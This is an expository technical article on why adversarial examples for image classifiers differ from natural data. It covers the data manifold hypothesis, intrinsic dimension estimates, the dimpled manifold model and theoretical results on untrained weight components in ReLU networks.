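# Why adversarial examples differ from natural data: the data manifold, smoothness, information measures and distribution distance

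## Adversarial examples, natural data and the idea of a data manifold

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a trained model gets it wrong. Natural data are inputs from the world or from a standard test set that no attacker has altered. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in the pixel values of a picture and return a class such as "cat" or "truck". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the day, labelled correctly, and added to each one a faint, computed pattern that made the network label it "ostrich". The altered photographs looked like the originals to a person.

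### The definition

Write $x$ for an input with true label $y$, $f$ for the classifier and $\delta$ for the change, or perturbation. Then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon,\qquad \text{and the true label of } x+\delta \text{ is still } y.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ is the rule for measuring the size of a change. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) lists the three usual choices of norm. The 0-norm counts the altered values, the 2-norm is straight-line distance, and the ∞-norm is the largest change to any single value. Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, but a fixed budget makes it easier to compare models.

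The most common budget is 8/255 in the ∞-norm, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 3,072 values in all. A file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore allows eight steps either way, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. An attack may change all 3,072 values at once, and changing each by the full 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance, or 2-norm, of about 1.74. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Bunzel (2026) analysed in *VanillaBench*, allows only 0.5 where it measures changes to the same photographs by the 2-norm.

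Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the attacker's budget. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run the strongest attacks they have. The accuracy they report is therefore an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs: at each step an attack searches the budget for the perturbation that most raises the model's loss (its numerical measure of error), and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to bring that loss down. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single problem,

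$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal D$ for the distribution of natural inputs with their labels, $L$ for the loss and $\mathcal S$ for the set of perturbations within the budget.

Accuracy on natural images and robust accuracy can differ greatly. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero at 8/255. Adversarial training closes much of the gap but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The most robust model in Bunzel's tally reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

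The condition on the true label is the weakest part of the definition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified very small budgets by noting that an 8-bit image file discards any difference finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to one. That argument does not cover a budget of eight such steps, where researchers mostly assume that the label stays the same. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their own model, the most robust of its time, failed on 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled those images, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer showed a recognisable object of their class. The team estimated average human accuracy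 on the whole attacked set at about 90%, assuming that people would correctly label every image the model got right. The estimate is rough because there were so few judges, but it means that some of the failures behind a benchmark score are not adversarial examples under the definition above. The problem is probably smaller for ordinary networks, which an attack can fool without changing anything a person would notice.

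### Natural data as a distribution and as a surface

Statistical learning theory treats natural data as draws from an unknown probability distribution $\mathcal D$ over inputs and labels. The training set is a sample from $\mathcal D$. As Serban and colleagues explain, the usual guarantees concern the average error under $\mathcal D$ and assume that training and test inputs are drawn from it independently. The guarantees no longer hold under a distribution shift, which is any difference between the training and test distributions. An attacked image is an unusual case because an algorithm computes it from a natural image and the model under attack.

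The support of $\mathcal D$ is the smallest closed set that carries all of its probability or, loosely, the region where natural inputs can occur. For images, this region is a tiny part of the input space, and choosing an image's 3,072 values at random almost always produces static. The manifold assumption adds that natural data lie on or near a smooth surface, the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Similarly, locating a point in space takes three coordinates, but latitude and longitude are enough for a point on the Earth's surface.

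The intrinsic dimension of data is the number of independent directions in which they vary locally, as opposed to the number of input coordinates. It can be estimated by counting neighbours, because on a surface of dimension $d$, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of data points inside by about $2^d$. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied an estimator based on this idea to standard image collections, varying the number of neighbours.

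| Collection | Input values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

These estimates call for some caution. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods on 698 pictures of one sculpted face. Most researchers take that collection to have three dimensions, two for the camera's position and one for the lighting. The eight estimates ranged from 3.49 to 25.71. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show that two of the most common estimators underestimate the true dimension, and that the error grows as the dimension rises. They add that the manifold assumption remains in dispute, and that different classes may occupy separate surfaces, each with its own dimension.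 But even if the ImageNet estimate were ten times too low, natural images would still vary in only a few hundred directions out of 150,528.

The words "on or near" matter because a perfect surface has no thickness and real photographs contain sensor noise, so strictly speaking every photograph lies slightly off the manifold. Saying that an input is off the manifold therefore means little without saying how far off it is and how far off natural inputs are.

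### Moving along the manifold or away from it

At any point on a manifold, the directions of the surrounding space divide in two. Tangent directions run along the surface, and normal directions stand at right angles to it. If the manifold has dimension $d$ in a space of dimension $D$, there are $d$ independent tangent directions and $D-d$ normal ones. Every perturbation is the sum of a part of each kind,

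$$\delta=\delta_{\parallel}+\delta_{\perp},\qquad \|\delta\|_2^2=\|\delta_{\parallel}\|_2^2+\|\delta_{\perp}\|_2^2 .$$

An on-manifold perturbation moves the input along the data manifold, following any curve in it, and an off-manifold perturbation moves the input away from the manifold at right angles. If the CIFAR-10 manifold has dimension $d=26$, then 3,046 of the 3,072 independent directions in input space are perpendicular to it, and a random perturbation has on average more than 99% of its squared length in those directions.

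The meaning of "true label" depends on whether an example is on the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) determines the true label of an on-manifold example from the data distribution, which gives the probability of each class at that point. There are no natural data off the manifold, so the true label there depends on human judgement.

An attacker may also combine the two kinds of movement, which can be far more dangerous than either alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, define an on-manifold risk for attackers who must stay on the manifold and a normal risk for attackers who must leave it at right angles. They prove that the on-manifold risk can be zero and the normal risk close to zero while an attacker free to move in any direction succeeds on every input. In their construction, all the data lie on a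 line segment and belong to a single class. The decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one answer to the other, runs high above the segment except at $n$ narrow dips, where it comes close. An attacker who moves along the segment never meets the boundary. One who moves straight up meets it only from directly beneath a dip, and the dips cover only $1/n$ of the segment in total. But with enough dips, every point has one close enough to reach by moving diagonally.

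### Three questions that often pass for one

Writers on the subject often treat "out of distribution" and "off the manifold" as the same thing. Serban and colleagues call adversarial examples intentional "distribution drifts". *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) defines an "in-distribution" adversarial risk by requiring the altered image to stay on the image manifold. This usage runs together three questions:

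- Does a population of adversarial inputs have a different distribution from natural data?
- Does one particular adversarial input lie off the data manifold?
- Does either of these facts cause the classifier's error?

As a population, attacked inputs almost necessarily have a different distribution from test inputs. If the distributions were the same, the classifier would get both wrong at the same low rate, and it does not. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) makes this argument. However, the argument does not establish whether individual attacked inputs lie off the data manifold. An attacker could leave all images unaltered and submit only the few natural photographs that a model misclassifies. The error rate would then be 100% and the distribution would have changed, but every input would still be a natural photograph.

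Leaving the manifold is not enough to cause an error. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations for a small network trained on MNIST, and an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. If the dimension estimates for MNIST are roughly right, almost all of that noise pointed off the manifold. So anyone who uses the manifold to explain adversarial examples also has to explain why some departures from it cause errors when most do not.

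The phrase "out of distribution" suits populations but, as Kindermans and Staats point out, applies poorly to individual images, because a distribution describes how often things occur. One roll of a six cannot show whether a die is loaded, and one photograph may likewise be a draw from $\mathcal D$ or from another distribution that overlaps with it. Low probability density does not show that an input is abnormal either, nor does high density show that it is normal. With 3,072 independent standard normal variables, for example, nearly every draw lies about 55 units from the centre, where the density is about $e^{-1536}$ times its peak value. The density is highest at the exact centre, which resembles no draw that anyone would ever see.

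Kindermans and Staats instead ask whether a point lies on the data manifold, because that is at least a question about the individual point. It is very hard to answer for natural images. Lenses distort in different ways and compression leaves traces, so nobody can say with confidence which small changes take a photograph off the manifold. They therefore built the Squiggles datasets, which consist of synthetic images with a known manifold.

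### An example in three dimensions

A toy case keeps the three questions apart. Suppose inputs have three coordinates, but natural data always have $x_3=0$, so that the data manifold is the flat plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The true label is the sign of $x_1$, on the plane and off it. A classifier returns the sign of

$$x_1+20\,x_3 .$$

On natural data the second term is zero, and the classifier makes no errors. At the point $(1,0,0)$, the score is 1. An attacker who stays on the plane must move a distance of 1, bringing $x_1$ down to 0, to reach the decision boundary. Beyond that point the true label changes too, so the result is not an adversarial example. An attacker who moves perpendicular to the plane reaches the boundary at only $x_3=-0.05$, because $1-20\times 0.05=0$. The shortest path to the boundary is almost perpendicular to the plane. Its length is $1/\sqrt{401}$, or about 0.0499,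 and 400/401 of its squared length comes from movement off the manifold.

Tanay and Griffin (2016) show in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that if the data do not vary in some direction, a flat boundary can tilt along that direction until it lies arbitrarily close to the data, without changing the classification of any data point. If the data vary slightly in that direction, tilting still changes few classifications. In one calculation with normally distributed data, the variance along the direction of tilt was a millionth of the variance across it, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changed only 0.2% of the classifications.

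In the toy case, all three questions have definite answers. Any attack from $(1,0,0)$ with a budget below 1 has to leave the plane that contains all natural data, so checking whether $x_3$ is zero separates the two populations completely. The distance of any one input from the manifold is $|x_3|$. Small attacks can succeed because leaving the plane makes a short route to error possible and the coefficient of 20 makes the route short. Leaving the plane does not always cause an error, since moving the starting point the other way, to $(1,0,0.05)$, takes it just as far off the manifold but raises the score to 2, and the classifier is then right by a wider margin. Replacing the coefficient with 0 increases the distance from $(1,0,0)$ to the boundary from 0.05 to 1. This changes no prediction on natural data, so natural data alone cannot distinguish the two classifiers. For real images, no known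 coordinate plays the role of $x_3$.

### Six explanations

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews several of the many explanations that researchers have offered. Six proposals bear on how adversarial inputs relate to natural data:

1. Adversarial examples leave the data manifold, and classifiers fail there because they learned only from data on or near it.
2. Classifiers also make mistakes on the manifold itself, at natural-looking inputs that a test set rarely happens to include.
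3. Natural data contain non-robust features, patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse, and classifiers rely on them.
4. A classifier's output, or the quantities it computes along the way, changes too sharply over short distances.
5. The weakness lies in what a network's internal outputs retain about the input and the label, as measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another.
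6. The set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which Salvatore and colleagues call its perceptual manifold, has far too many dimensions, so that any image lies close to every class.

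## The view that adversarial examples leave the data manifold

On this view, adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, where training never corrects the classifier. Its supporters must show that attacked inputs leave the manifold, and explain why such a small departure is enough to cause a misclassification when random noise also leaves the manifold and usually does no harm.

### From rare pockets to spare directions

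Szegedy and colleagues had an early form of the idea, describing adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever hits. The manifold they had in mind was one that the network represents, not the surface of natural images. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. A random draw from the number line is irrational with probability one, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

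Tanay and Griffin described a classifier that behaves this way. The true class of a number is its sign, and the classifier gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. It makes no errors on random draws, but every number has misclassified neighbours arbitrarily close to it. They objected that nobody had explained why a deep network should learn such an odd rule. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks made it possible.

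In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) propose a geometric explanation in place of the pockets. They give each class its own manifold of dimension $k$ in an input space of dimension $d$. The codimension, $d-k$, is the number of directions at right angles to the manifold. An attacker may start from any point on a manifold and move up to $\epsilon$, so a robust classifier has to be right everywhere in a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the manifold. The tube has dimension $d$ even when the manifold is only a curve. A classifier can therefore be right at every natural input and still be wrong in much of the tube.

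Adversarial training tries to secure the tube by searching a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell worked out how little of the tube these balls can fill. With $n$ training points, the balls have at most $n$ times the volume of one $d$-dimensional ball. The tube contains a perpendicular ball of dimension $d-k$ at every point of the manifold, so its volume is at least that of the smaller ball times the size of the manifold, $\mathrm{vol}_k(\mathcal M)$. Dividing the first by the second gives

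$$\frac{\text{volume of the balls}}{\text{volume of the tube}}\;\le\;\frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{n\,\epsilon^k}{\mathrm{vol}_k(\mathcal M)},$$

where $V_j$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $j$ dimensions. The bound holds as long as the tube is too thin to run into itself. For a fixed training set it goes to zero as the codimension grows.

One of their synthetic datasets, PLANES, shows how fast this happens. It consists of two parallel squares 2 units apart, one per class, each 20 units wide. A grid of 450 training points puts every part of both squares within 1 unit of a training point, so balls of radius 1 around the training points cover the squares completely. With $k=2$ and $\epsilon=1$, the bound becomes $2\pi/d$ times the number of training points per unit of area. The balls therefore cover at most 29% of the tube at codimension 10, 3.5% at codimension 100 and 0.7% at codimension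 500.

As the argument predicts, networks adversarially trained on PLANES with $\epsilon=1$ still had adversarial examples at smaller distances in the experiments, and these distances shrank as the codimension rose. Training on 6,498 points instead of 450 made the networks more robust, but still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the class of the closest training point, using only the original 450. Each training point's Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other training point, extends far at right angles to the data, so moving off a square rarely changes which class is nearest. A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), modifies adversarial training to use these cells and reports the best robustness of its time on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

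The nearest-neighbour result supports the claim that errors in the tube depend on how a classifier fills in the space around its data. It also shows that spare directions alone are not enough to make a classifier fragile, since the nearest-neighbour classifier had just as many as the networks did. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also designed an attack directly against nearest neighbours on MNIST. It succeeded, but the altered digits began to look like digits of the wrong class.

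### How perpendicular is a random direction?

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then measured the direction of attacks on a second dataset, CIRCLES. Its two classes are concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. Ordinary networks became steadily less robust as the codimension rose. For each network, they took one gradient step of length 1 from a data point and recorded the angle between that step and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The last column below gives the figure for random directions, which follows from geometry alone.

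| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° of perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

In low codimension, the attacks are far more perpendicular than random directions. But at codimension 1 the circles lie in a plane, with no unused dimension. The only direction in the plane perpendicular to a circle is along its radius, which leads to the other circle, so the 88% reflects attacks that move toward the other class. At codimension 500, where the argument from spare directions should be strongest, the attacks are slightly less perpendicular than random directions.

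Most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. A random direction in a space of dimension $d$ has on average a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length along a manifold of dimension $k$. With 10 manifold dimensions among the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the fraction is about 1.3%, and a typical random direction is within about 6.5 degrees of perpendicular. We should therefore expect to measure an attack as nearly perpendicular even if the manifold had nothing to do with it.

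Perpendicularity also cannot be what makes a perturbation harmful, because random noise is perpendicular to the manifold too. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise so strong that MNIST digits were hardly readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Evidence for the manifold view has to show that attacks are more perpendicular than chance, that a classifier's output changes unusually fast off the manifold, or that errors off the manifold respond differently to some intervention than errors on it.

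### Letters with a known manifold

Checking whether an attacked image has left the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele made a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold is known. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter by random amounts and draws the result on a 28 × 28 pixel grid, 112 times for each combination of letter and typeface. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image: two for the shift, two for the shear, one for the scale and one for the rotation. The manifold is the set of images that the program can draw. The program is differentiable, so gradient descent can search the manifold.

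They attacked small convolutional networks with an ∞-norm budget of 0.3 and looked for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial image $\tilde x$. Writing $\mathrm{dec}$ for the drawing program and $z$ for its six numbers, this projection is

$$\pi(\tilde x)=\mathrm{dec}(\tilde z),\qquad \tilde z=\arg\min_z\|\mathrm{dec}(z)-\tilde x\|_2 .$$

The search kept the letter and typeface of the original image. It almost always returned the original image, so the distance from the adversarial image to the manifold about equaled the size of the perturbation, $\|\tilde x-\pi(\tilde x)\|_2\approx\|\delta\|_2$. Stutz and colleagues concluded that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold almost perpendicularly.

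They repeated the test on EMNIST, a larger MNIST-style collection of handwritten characters. No drawing program exists for handwriting, so they approximated the manifold more crudely. They took the 50 natural images nearest to the adversarial image, formed the flat subspace spanned by the differences between those images and the original, and projected onto it by least squares. The distance to the manifold again roughly matched the size of the perturbation.

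In FONTS, individual attacked images do lie off the manifold, by about as much as the attacker moved them, which settles one of the questions that the three-dimensional toy example separated. The search measured the distance to only one letter in one typeface, but a noise-like perturbation is unlikely to have turned the image into another letter or typeface. The result doesn't show anything special about attacks, because random noise would also move an image off the manifold. If the manifold were flat and had six directions out of 784, the noise would end up at a distance of 99.6% of its own length from it, or 97% with 50 directions.

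Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the right angle. Suppose training has made the expected loss $g$ constant along the manifold near $x$, at a value close to zero. Then $g(x')-g(x)=0$ for any nearby point $x'$ on the manifold, and by the mean value theorem the gradient of $g$ at some point between the two is perpendicular to $x'-x$. As $x'$ approaches $x$, the direction of $x'-x$ approaches a tangent direction, so $\nabla g(x)$ is perpendicular to every tangent direction. An attack that follows the gradient therefore leaves the manifold at a right angle. The argument determines only the gradient's direction, so the gradient could still be too small for any attack within the budget to succeed.

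Their other experiments are stronger evidence. An on-manifold attack changes the six numbers instead of the pixels,

$$\max_{\zeta}\;L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta,$$

and so can produce only pictures that the program could have drawn anyway. With $\eta=0.3$ it found letters that a network misread after a slight turn or shear. On EMNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and on CelebA (photographs of faces), the team trained a generative network for each class to play the part of the drawing program. The attacks then made changes that a person could name, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. On-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones and usually changed the image more.

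The team then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, and their success rate closely followed the test error on FONTS and EMNIST. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. At a budget of 0.3, this might be because an attack that nearly always succeeds can't do much better against a worse network. But the success rate of weaker attacks in the 2-norm was also independent of the test error.

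Training on more natural images corrects errors on the manifold but not ordinary adversarial examples, as expected if the ordinary ones lie where natural images never occur. Random noise does not explain this result, because the result is a difference in how two kinds of error respond to the same change in training.

The two kinds of error also respond differently to training on attacked images. On-manifold adversarial training uses the worst on-manifold image within $\eta$ of each training image. On FONTS this reduced the test error considerably, especially with few training images, but did little against ordinary attacks. The gain in accuracy was smaller on EMNIST and nearly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative networks imitated the manifold less well. On Fashion-MNIST, training on the worst shifts and rotations of each image restored the gain. Ordinary adversarial training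 did make networks robust to ordinary attacks, but these networks needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normally trained ones. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network also having to learn about noise patterns that natural images never contain.

### The dimpled manifold model

None of this explains why the decision boundary runs so close to natural images. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an answer based on how the boundary moves during training. They picture natural images as a flat horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with clusters of red and blue training images arranged on it like a chessboard. The natural guess is that a network separates them with vertical walls. In their account it ends up with a boundary that is almost horizontal:

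1. The random starting weights put the boundary somewhere, perhaps well above the sheet. All the images beneath it then get the same answer, say blue.
2. In the clinging phase, each misclassified red image pulls the boundary down towards itself. The blue images are already on the correct side and exert no pull. Within a few passes through the data, the boundary lies along the sheet.
3. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends so that it passes just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones.
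4. Meanwhile the network's score comes to change very fast with height. The faster it changes, the shallower the dimples can be, and a boundary with shallow dimples needs to bend less.

The three-dimensional classifier with score $x_1+20x_3$ has a boundary of this kind, but without the bends. For $x_1$ between −1 and 1, the boundary stays within 0.05 of the plane of natural data, passing below the positive points and above the negative ones.

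This picture would explain several known facts. Adversarial perturbations are small because the dimples are shallow. They look like noise because they run at right angles to any direction that would turn one natural image into another. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the boundary must turn more sharply between neighbouring clusters, which makes the network harder to train and reduces its accuracy somewhat. Shamir and colleagues also offer a geometric interpretation of the experiment in which a network trained on attacked images with the wrong labels still does well on natural ones.

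In two and three dimensions they could plot the boundary. They trained networks with one hidden layer on points along a line in a square, and on points in a plane inside a cube. In both cases the boundary first moved onto the data and then bent around the points. For CIFAR-10 they tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary while a large network trained. It dropped during the first few passes and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two phases only loosely, because the distance could be just as small if the boundary cut across the manifold close to the images instead of lying along it. The distance was also fairly small before training began, which they attributed to the high dimension of the space.

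For their main measurements, they estimated the manifold around real images with autoencoders, networks that compress an image to $k$ numbers and then reconstruct it. Changing each of the $k$ numbers slightly, one at a time, moves the reconstruction in $k$ directions, which they used as the tangent directions. They trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. They then ran the same attack without restriction, with every step confined to the tangent directions, and with every step confined to the perpendicular ones. The table gives the mean 2-norm distance at which each attack first succeeded, and its last column gives the ratio that $k$ random directions would produce.

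| Collection | Input values $n$ | Tangent directions $k$ | Unrestricted attack | Perpendicular attack | Tangent attack | Tangent ÷ unrestricted | Ratio for random directions, $\sqrt{n/k}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

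Attacks off the manifold are up to six times shorter than attacks along it, but the last column undermines this as evidence for the model. Over such short distances a classifier is close to linear, an approximation that Shamir and colleagues also use. An attacker restricted to $k$ directions can exploit only the part of the gradient that lies in them. If those directions have no special relation to the network, that part has about $\sqrt{k/n}$ of the gradient's length, and the attack has to go $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as far. A perpendicular attack loses only that small part, so it should be 1% or 2% longer than an unrestricted one. The measured distances are close to these values, and they would be much the same if the autoencoders had chosen their directions at random.

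Shamir and colleagues also measured perpendicularity directly, with a similar result. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its component tangent to the manifold. The ratio averaged 3.68 on MNIST, 5.59 on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on ImageNet, while the values expected by chance were 7, 4.89 and 6.48. By their criterion, only a ratio above chance shows a real preference for leaving the manifold, and only CIFAR-10 meets it. On MNIST the network was, if anything, more sensitive along the manifold, with an average squared gradient per tangent direction nearly four times that per perpendicular direction. They suggest this is because a linear classifier already does well on MNIST.

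They also found that the tangent part of a perturbation produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the network's scores on the three collections. But when a perturbation follows the gradient of a nearly linear function, the tangent part's share of the change must equal its share of the perturbation's squared length. The ratios above imply shares of about 7%, 3% and 3%, so the scores add little information beyond the angles.

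The argument from the number of directions still holds. Most of a network's sensitivity lies off the manifold because most directions do, and a small perturbation can combine thousands of them. The dimpled manifold model adds the claim that training makes the score especially steep at right angles to the data. Measurements on real images support that claim weakly on CIFAR-10 and not at all on the other two datasets.

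The reliability of even these results depends on the autoencoders, whose average reconstruction error in the 2-norm was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet. The team computed the tangent directions at the reconstruction but applied them at the original image, and on ImageNet the reconstruction was about 260 times further from the original than the adversarial example was. The same appendix also lists mean squared errors. If these are averages per pixel value, the reconstruction errors would be at most about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, which doesn't agree with the first set of figures. Even these smaller errors exceed the adversarial distance on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

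Both ratios also depend on the number of tangent directions, $k$. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their $k$ may be too large. For ImageNet it is 3,584, more than 80 times Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of 43. With 43 directions, the chance ratio would be 59. The measured ratio would also change, but nobody can predict by how much from the published figures.

Judging by the pictures, the autoencoders did capture something about the images. An attack on a CIFAR-10 plane, confined to the tangent directions, shortened the wings and added colour, apparently making the plane look more like a bird. In another attack, from plane to ship, the tangent part of the perturbation tinted the ground blue, like the sea. The perpendicular attacks produced low-level noise around the object. On ImageNet, the tangent attacks were too small relative to the image size to make a visible difference.

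### What training leaves unchanged

A theorem supplies the mechanism that the pockets lacked, at least for flat data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, assume that all natural inputs lie in a flat subspace $P$ that passes through the origin and leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions unused. The network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

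$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x),$$

and its answer is the sign of $N(x)$. Training adjusts the weights $w_i$ and leaves each $u_i$ at its starting value of $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$. The coordinates of each $w_i$ start as random numbers with variance $1/d$, a standard choice.

Consider one step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, on a training input $x_j$ with label $y_j=\pm1$. It changes the weights of each neuron that is active on $x_j$, meaning one for which $w_i\cdot x_j>0$, by

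$$\Delta w_i=-\eta\,L'\big(y_jN(x_j)\big)\,y_j\,u_i\,x_j ,$$

where $L'$ is the derivative of the loss. The change is a multiple of the input $x_j$, and every input lies in $P$. However many steps follow, their sum lies in $P$ too. The part of $w_i$ at right angles to $P$ therefore keeps its random starting value for good.

In the three-dimensional example, natural data have $x_3=0$, so for a linear score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$ each training step adds a multiple of $(x_1,x_2,0)$ to the weights. Training can raise $w_1$ and bring $w_2$ to zero, but it never changes $w_3$. The final score can be $x_1+20x_3$ only if $w_3$ started at 20. Standard initialization gives weights of about $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58. With $w_3$ at that value and $w_1=1$, an attacker starting at $(1,0,0)$ would have to move about 1.7 off the plane to bring the score to zero, so one leftover weight is nearly harmless.

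Leftover weights can have a large combined effect when there are thousands of unused directions. With 3,072 inputs, each leftover weight is about 0.018. If almost all directions are unused, the leftover weights of a single neuron form a vector of length close to 1. An attacker who moves a distance of 1 along that vector changes the neuron's input by about 1, but changes a typical pixel value by only 0.018, which is between four and five steps on the scale from 0 to 255. This move is short compared with natural inputs, which have a length of about 55 if their values are around 1.

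The first theorem of Melamed and colleagues makes this precise for the whole network. If $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active at an input $x_0$ in $P$, then with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$ the part of the network's gradient perpendicular to $P$ has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

With half the neurons active and almost all directions unused, this is about 0.5, no matter how long training lasts. The second theorem gives a perturbation, at right angles to the data, that flips the network's prediction. Its length is at most a constant times the size of the output $N(x_0)$, provided that a fixed fraction of the relevant neurons is active and a fixed fraction of the dimensions is unused. The perturbation lies along the same line for every input, so the same pattern can be used to attack all of them.

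The second theorem requires $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which is restrictive. With natural logarithms, this condition allows at most three hidden neurons for inputs the size of an MNIST digit and at most eight for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The team regards this as a limitation of the proof technique. The theorem about the gradient has no such condition.

If leftover weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should help. Melamed and colleagues show that starting weights with standard deviation $\beta$ limit the perpendicular gradient to at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. Reducing $\beta$ from the usual $1/\sqrt d$ to $1/(d\sqrt2)$ lowers the gradient to $1/\sqrt d$ or less, so an attacker has to move the input by about its own length to change the output by 1. Regularisation with a penalty of $\tfrac12\lambda\|w\|^2$ on the weights works more gradually, multiplying the leftover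 part by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. For CIFAR-10-sized inputs, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, reaching the same guarantee would take about 87,000 steps.

An experiment supported this in a network slightly deeper than the theorem covers. The team projected MNIST onto its 32 leading principal components, the directions in which the digits vary most, so that the data lay in a flat subspace. They trained three-layer networks, dividing the first layer's starting weights by larger and larger factors, and attacked 200 points each time. With smaller starting weights, perpendicular and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the subspace hardly changed. This is rare evidence that changing the proposed cause changes the vulnerability. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* reports that aligning a model's gradients with selected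 principal variations in the data also improved robustness against gradient-based attacks.

Real images do not lie in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance of MNIST and 216 for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. The data still vary in other directions, and training can alter the weights there too, even if only slowly. Curvature weakens the mechanism further. A circle is one-dimensional, but its points span a plane, so training on them can also alter weights in the direction perpendicular to the circle within that plane. A strongly curved manifold may span most of the input space and leave few weights frozen. Melamed and colleagues pose the case of curved manifolds as an open problem.

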